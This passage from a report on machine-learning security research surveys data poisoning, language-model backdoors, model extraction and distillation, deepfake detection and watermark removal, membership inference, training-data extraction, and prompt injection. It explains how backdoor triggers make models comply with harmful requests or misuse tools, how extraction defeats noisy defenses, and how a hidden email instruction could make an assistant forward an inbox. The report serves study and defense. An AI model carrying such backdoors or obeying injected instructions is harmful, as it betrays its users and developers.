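These studies found large differences between datasets, and it was unclear whether some data was truly resistant or the attacks were too weak. Again with the center's support, Suya, Zhang and colleagues investigated this question for linear classifiers in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). They ran the best available attacks on seven datasets, adding 3% poisoned data and using no defenses.

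| Dataset | Error before attack | Increase in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
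| Enron, borderline emails removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns compare three quantities, all measured along the direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the centers of the two classes, spread is how much examples vary within a class, and reach is the size of the region in which the attacker may place poisoned examples. Data resists poisoning when separation is large compared with both spread and reach.

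The bound L + εm helps explain why. L, the loss on clean data, is low when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and a short reach limits m, the largest loss that a poisoned example can cause. Accuracy before the attack is a poor guide to how much damage the attack will do. The classifier was almost perfect on the Enron emails without borderline cases, yet its error increased the most on that dataset.

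Suya and colleagues suggest that filters work by limiting what an attacker can do. On the Enron emails, a filter lowered the error under attack from 34.8% to 28.8%, still very high. Better features, taken from a network trained on clean data, helped more in a test with photographs of trucks and ships. The team proved what the best attack achieves only for a simple one-dimensional model, and for real datasets they found a correlation. Their results also cover only indiscriminate attacks. They class the census records as resistant, but the 2020 attack, which used four times as much poison, made the model wrong about almost everyone in one group.

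### A near-constant number of documents

Language models learn from very large datasets, and much of the text comes from the public web, which attackers can edit. Earlier studies of this threat assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and worked independently of the center.

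Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (word fragments). Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

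The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In these tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned data.

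The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs testing a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that some sets of poisoned examples failed to create a backdoor alone but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. A filter that checks each example separately can therefore underestimate the danger, much as the filters in the 2018 study did.

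Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that developers give a model before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports such a test on two small models. In one set of results for the larger model, the backdoor worked 0.8% of the time after the initial training, 8.7% after fine-tuning and 4.8% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Later training did not reliably remove the backdoor, though the attack was weak throughout.

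### Whether guarantees can work at this scale

These findings expose a weakness in threat models that specify only the fraction of the data an attacker can corrupt. A bound such as L + εm limits the average loss on ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. With a share of 0.00016%, far smaller than any ε discussed above, the bound would allow almost no damage on average, yet a model could satisfy it and still fail every time the trigger appears. For backdoors, a threat model needs to specify how many documents the attacker can plant, and a guarantee has to cover inputs that contain the trigger.

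Guarantees of this type exist for classifiers. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. One poisoned example can corrupt only one model, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes. A developer would have to train at least 501 models, each on about a five-hundredth of the data, and a language model trained on so little text would be much less capable.

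*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first provable guarantees against poisoning for models that generate text. The guarantees cover training on instruction following, software tool use and human preferences, which usually comes after the initial training on web text. No known defense offers a comparable guarantee for the initial training, where an attacker can plant documents by publishing them online.

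## Model theft, fake content and the security of deployed systems

### Why working models attract attackers

The center's third research direction covers attacks that misuse the outputs of a model working as intended, unlike the attacks covered so far, which make a model fail. An attacker can query a model enough times to train a copy on its answers, or publish a generative model's output as though a person had written, said or filmed it. Both problems grow as models improve, because better outputs make better training data and more convincing fakes.

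### Recovering a model from its answers

By 2018, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were selling predictions from models whose parameters customers could not see. One of the simplest such models is linear regression, a weighted sum of d features plus an offset. If the service returns exact answers, a customer can recover the weights and offset with d + 1 queries.

A linear model with two features computes f(x₁, x₂) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If it returns 3 for the input (0, 0), then b is 3. If it then returns 5 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0, 1), w₁ is 2 and w₂ is −1. For a model with d features, any d + 1 inputs work as long as their equations are independent and so have only one solution.

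Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that a company gains little protection against model theft by returning only a yes or a no. The researchers, mainly from Wisconsin and San Diego and partly funded by the center, noticed that a thief, like a developer who pays experts to label data, wants to learn as much as possible from each label. Active learning, an established branch of machine learning, does this by choosing the most informative examples to label.

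The researchers showed that any active-learning algorithm that can invent its own examples also works as an extraction attack, with the same number of queries. Such an algorithm can need far fewer examples than one that learns from random ones. Suppose a classifier has one feature and answers "yes" above some threshold between 0 and 1. A learner that sees random examples needs roughly 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner that queries the midpoint of the remaining range halves it each time and needs only ten.

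In their main test, they copied a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features. They recovered its weights almost exactly with 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. Copying one model with a curved boundary, trained on census records, took 48 queries, compared with 10,901 in an earlier attack. A decision tree for similar records took 244,188 queries, which would have cost about $24. The earlier attack on such trees needed far fewer queries, but it relied on the service revealing which branch produced each answer.

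The first of two defenses they examined has the service reverse each answer with a fixed probability ρ below one half. A thief can ask every question many times and take the majority answer, which multiplies the original number of queries, q, by at most 8 ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)², where δ is a small chance of failure. For 900 queries, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 2,300. In practice, a better algorithm needed only 40 times the original number of queries, so the copy cost $3.65. The defense would also have reversed two in five of the answers given to paying customers.

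The other defense answers each query with a slightly different, randomly drawn model, so the answers vary mostly for inputs near the boundary. Active learning failed because it queries those inputs, where the answers were close to random. But the researchers then queried inputs in random directions, added up those that got a "yes" and subtracted those that got a "no". The total points roughly along the model's weights. A rough copy took up to 10,000 queries and a precise one about ten million, or $1,000 at the same price. The defense therefore made precise theft much more expensive but didn't prevent it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspected that a service would have to give up some accuracy to do better.

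These results cover fairly simple models, and the researchers left neural networks for later work. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) disputes the broader claim that attackers can copy complex models with a few queries, and attributes most of the reported success to data the attackers already had. Active learning has still proved useful to attackers. *ALDEN* (2026) uses it to extract private data from systems that look up documents before answering.

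A company that cannot prevent others from copying its model can still try to prove that they did. It can plant a harmless backdoor in the model as a mark of ownership, then test whether a suspected copy responds to the same trigger. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, thought that thieves had the advantage because the owner must plant the mark first and the thief can then try to remove it.

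### Distillation becomes a dispute between governments

A language model can return pages of text, sometimes with its reasoning, which gives a thief much more to learn from than a yes-or-no answer. Developers use such text for distillation, in which a weaker "student" model is trained on the output of a stronger "teacher". They usually want to reproduce particular skills, such as programming, rather than make an exact copy.

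Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges per account helps explain why distillation can be hard to distinguish from heavy ordinary use.

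The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) took up the accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also described a gray market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. But they published little evidence, and some of their dates are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but these models came out in August and September 2025.

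China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. The ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, supports parts of both accounts. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of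 use. A US official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work considered it one of several factors, along with better engineering and data.

The US agencies advised companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which is close to the defenses that Chandrasekaran and colleagues had tested. This spares other customers unless the company wrongly suspects them. The agencies also reported that distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Tighter controls may only push distillers to other companies' models. Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

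### Predictions about fake content

The center's investigators approached fake content mainly as a policy problem. Boneh and McDaniel wrote *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) with Papernot and Andrew Grotto, a policy researcher at Stanford. They started from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, and predicted that machines would eventually produce any form of human communication convincingly. They imagined "sophisbots", fake people with faces, opinions and assigned tasks, which could hold almost unlimited conversations at once.

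They considered three technical defenses and expected none to be enough:

- **Detection.** Software can look for flaws such as unnatural blinking. But the leading image generators of the time learned by trying to fool a detector, so a developer could use each new detector to train a better generator.
- **Provenance**, a secure record of where content came from. A camera could sign its videos with a secret key. Ordinary editing might break the signature, however, and a forger could play a fake on a screen and film it with an approved camera.
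- **Total accountability.** Public figures could record their whole lives in order to disprove fakes, at an obvious cost to their privacy.

They therefore looked for ways to influence everyone involved. Politicians could promise not to make deepfakes of their rivals, and courts could treat a deepfake made without the subject's consent as defamation. Developers could face liability if their software did not mark its output. Platforms could label suspected fakes and publish their rules, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could then enforce.

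*Preparing for the Age of Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2020) followed as a short version for policymakers. It went further than the longer version by suggesting that governments could make it a crime to use this type of generator "in any context". That would have outlawed the medical and artistic uses that the brief praised. On a 2022 slide, the center listed the brief among its outreach work, but none of the three research results highlighted there dealt with fake content or model theft.

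### Detectors, watermarks and labels since 2025

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) acknowledges that language models now pass traditional forms of the Turing test, so the prediction about conversation has come true. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

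Detection has also struggled, partly because detectors learn from existing fakes and new generators make different mistakes. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On this collection, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but could not match human forensic experts.

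A generator can watermark its output by adding a hidden pattern that a matching detector can find. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner attacked seven image watermarks without access to their detectors. Detectors could then find even the most resilient watermark in at most 43% of the altered images. Watermarking can still catch people who don't try to remove the pattern, but only if their generator adds one.

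Cameras from several makers now digitally sign their pictures under an industry standard called C2PA. In September 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III to make it sign a picture that came from elsewhere, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Boneh and colleagues had worried that someone could get the same result by filming a screen. Labels also fail when platforms ignore them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a labeled AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see this.

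These failures support the argument for regulating platforms as well as improving the technology. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this rule. The law resembles the 2019 proposals, but it doesn't cover political deepfakes or fake people.

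By 2023 the concern had widened from fake media to computer attacks in general. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2023), including Jha and Song, reported on a workshop at Google that Stanford and Wisconsin helped organize. They warned that attackers could use generative models to invent new attacks and to carry out existing ones faster and more effectively. They called this a dual-use dilemma because the same abilities, such as writing code, also help defenders.

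### What a model reveals about its training data

A model's answers can also expose its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, confirming that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on.

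In an early paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Reza Shokri and colleagues trained models of shoppers' purchases on commercial services. Their attack inferred whether a record was in a model's training set, with a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. Half the records in their tests came from the training set, which makes the attack look more useful than it might be in practice. If an attack is right 94% of the time about members and non-members alike, and only 100 of 10,000 people are members, it will flag 94 members and 594 non-members, so only about 14% of the people it flags are members.

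Evans and his colleagues at Virginia designed an attack that guesses whether a record was used to train a model. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2021), they showed that its positive guesses were usually right even when few of the records tested had been used in training. The paper is one of nine on privacy listed on UVA SRG's *Machine Learning Privacy*. Privacy was outside the center's plan, so the paper is best treated as related work.

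Language models proved harder to attack. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan, Evans and others tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most cases. The models were trained on a huge number of texts, most of them seen only about once. Member and non-member texts also overlap, since the same phrases appear in both. Some earlier attacks had seemed to succeed because the non-member texts were newer, so the attacks were detecting the texts' dates instead of their membership.

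An attacker who can't tell whether a given text was in a language model's training set may still be able to extract other training texts word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually reproduced training text instead, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages.

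### What "end-to-end" came to mean

The award was titled "End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems". A deployed system includes the hardware that runs the model, the software around it and the people who use it. Papernot argued in 2018 that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it. For example, the chip that runs a model may leak the data it processes, even if the model resists adversarial examples well.

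No known paper credited to the center uses hardware to protect a model while it runs. The closest work by one of its investigators is *Slalom* (2018), which Florian Tramèr and Boneh released a few months before the center began. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Enclaves are slow, so Slalom sends the heaviest calculations to an ordinary graphics chip, which may return false results.

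Most of these calculations multiply an input x by a matrix of weights, W. The enclave hides x by adding a random mask r, and the chip returns W(x + r). The enclave then subtracts Wr, which it calculated in advance, to get Wx. It can check the chip's work with a random test that takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. With both protections, Slalom ran 4 to 11 times faster than an enclave working alone. Slalom keeps a customer's data private and the results correct, but the weights are visible on the chip, so it does not protect the model from theft by whoever runs the machine.

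McDaniel turned to the security of the wider system in June 2019, when he and John Launchbury of the technology company Galois led a three-day workshop for the US government. Small (2019), in *Professor leads national workshop, authors cybersecurity report for White House*, reported that the White House chose McDaniel largely because of the center. The workshop's report called for an engineering discipline for AI and warned that people do not know how to use AI assistants and self-driving vehicles securely. McDaniel compared AI unfavorably with aviation and civil engineering. He was surprised by how long the experts spent discussing whether the public would trust the technology.

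The center's own research remained mostly about models and their data. In practice, "end-to-end" referred more to the path from training to use than to the layers of a deployed system. The study of domain constraints came closest to addressing the system around the model, since it considered what a system could check before an input reached the model.

### Comparison with NIST's 2025 taxonomy

Seven years after the center began, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It first separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. It then sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker damages: availability (whether the system remains usable), integrity (whether it behaves correctly) or privacy. For generative AI, it adds a category for misuse.

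| Attack | Center's plan, 2018 | NIST taxonomy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Inference time | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Training time | Availability, integrity or privacy, depending on the attack |
| Model extraction | Abuses of ML | Privacy |
| Membership inference | Not mentioned | Privacy |
| Fake content | Abuses of ML | No category of its own |
| Prompt injection | Not mentioned | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse |

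NIST's taxonomy groups model extraction with membership inference, which makes sense because both use a model's answers to learn something its owner wants to keep secret. The center had grouped extraction with fake content instead. The taxonomy is less useful for fakes because it covers attacks on AI systems, and a forger using an unrestricted model attacks the public without harming the model.

The main additions concern generative models and agents (models that can use software tools). The taxonomy covers supply chain attacks, such as tampered models that developers obtain from others. It also separates direct prompt attacks, in which the user writes the malicious text, from indirect prompt injection, in which the text is in material that the model reads. For example, an email assistant might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

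Such a message is an adversarial input, so it would fit the center's first direction. But measures based on small changes to an input are of little use for assessing it, and the damage depends on what the system allows the model to do. A developer can limit that damage without making the model more robust, for instance by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. This works only if users read what they approve, a human problem of the kind the 2019 workshop raised.
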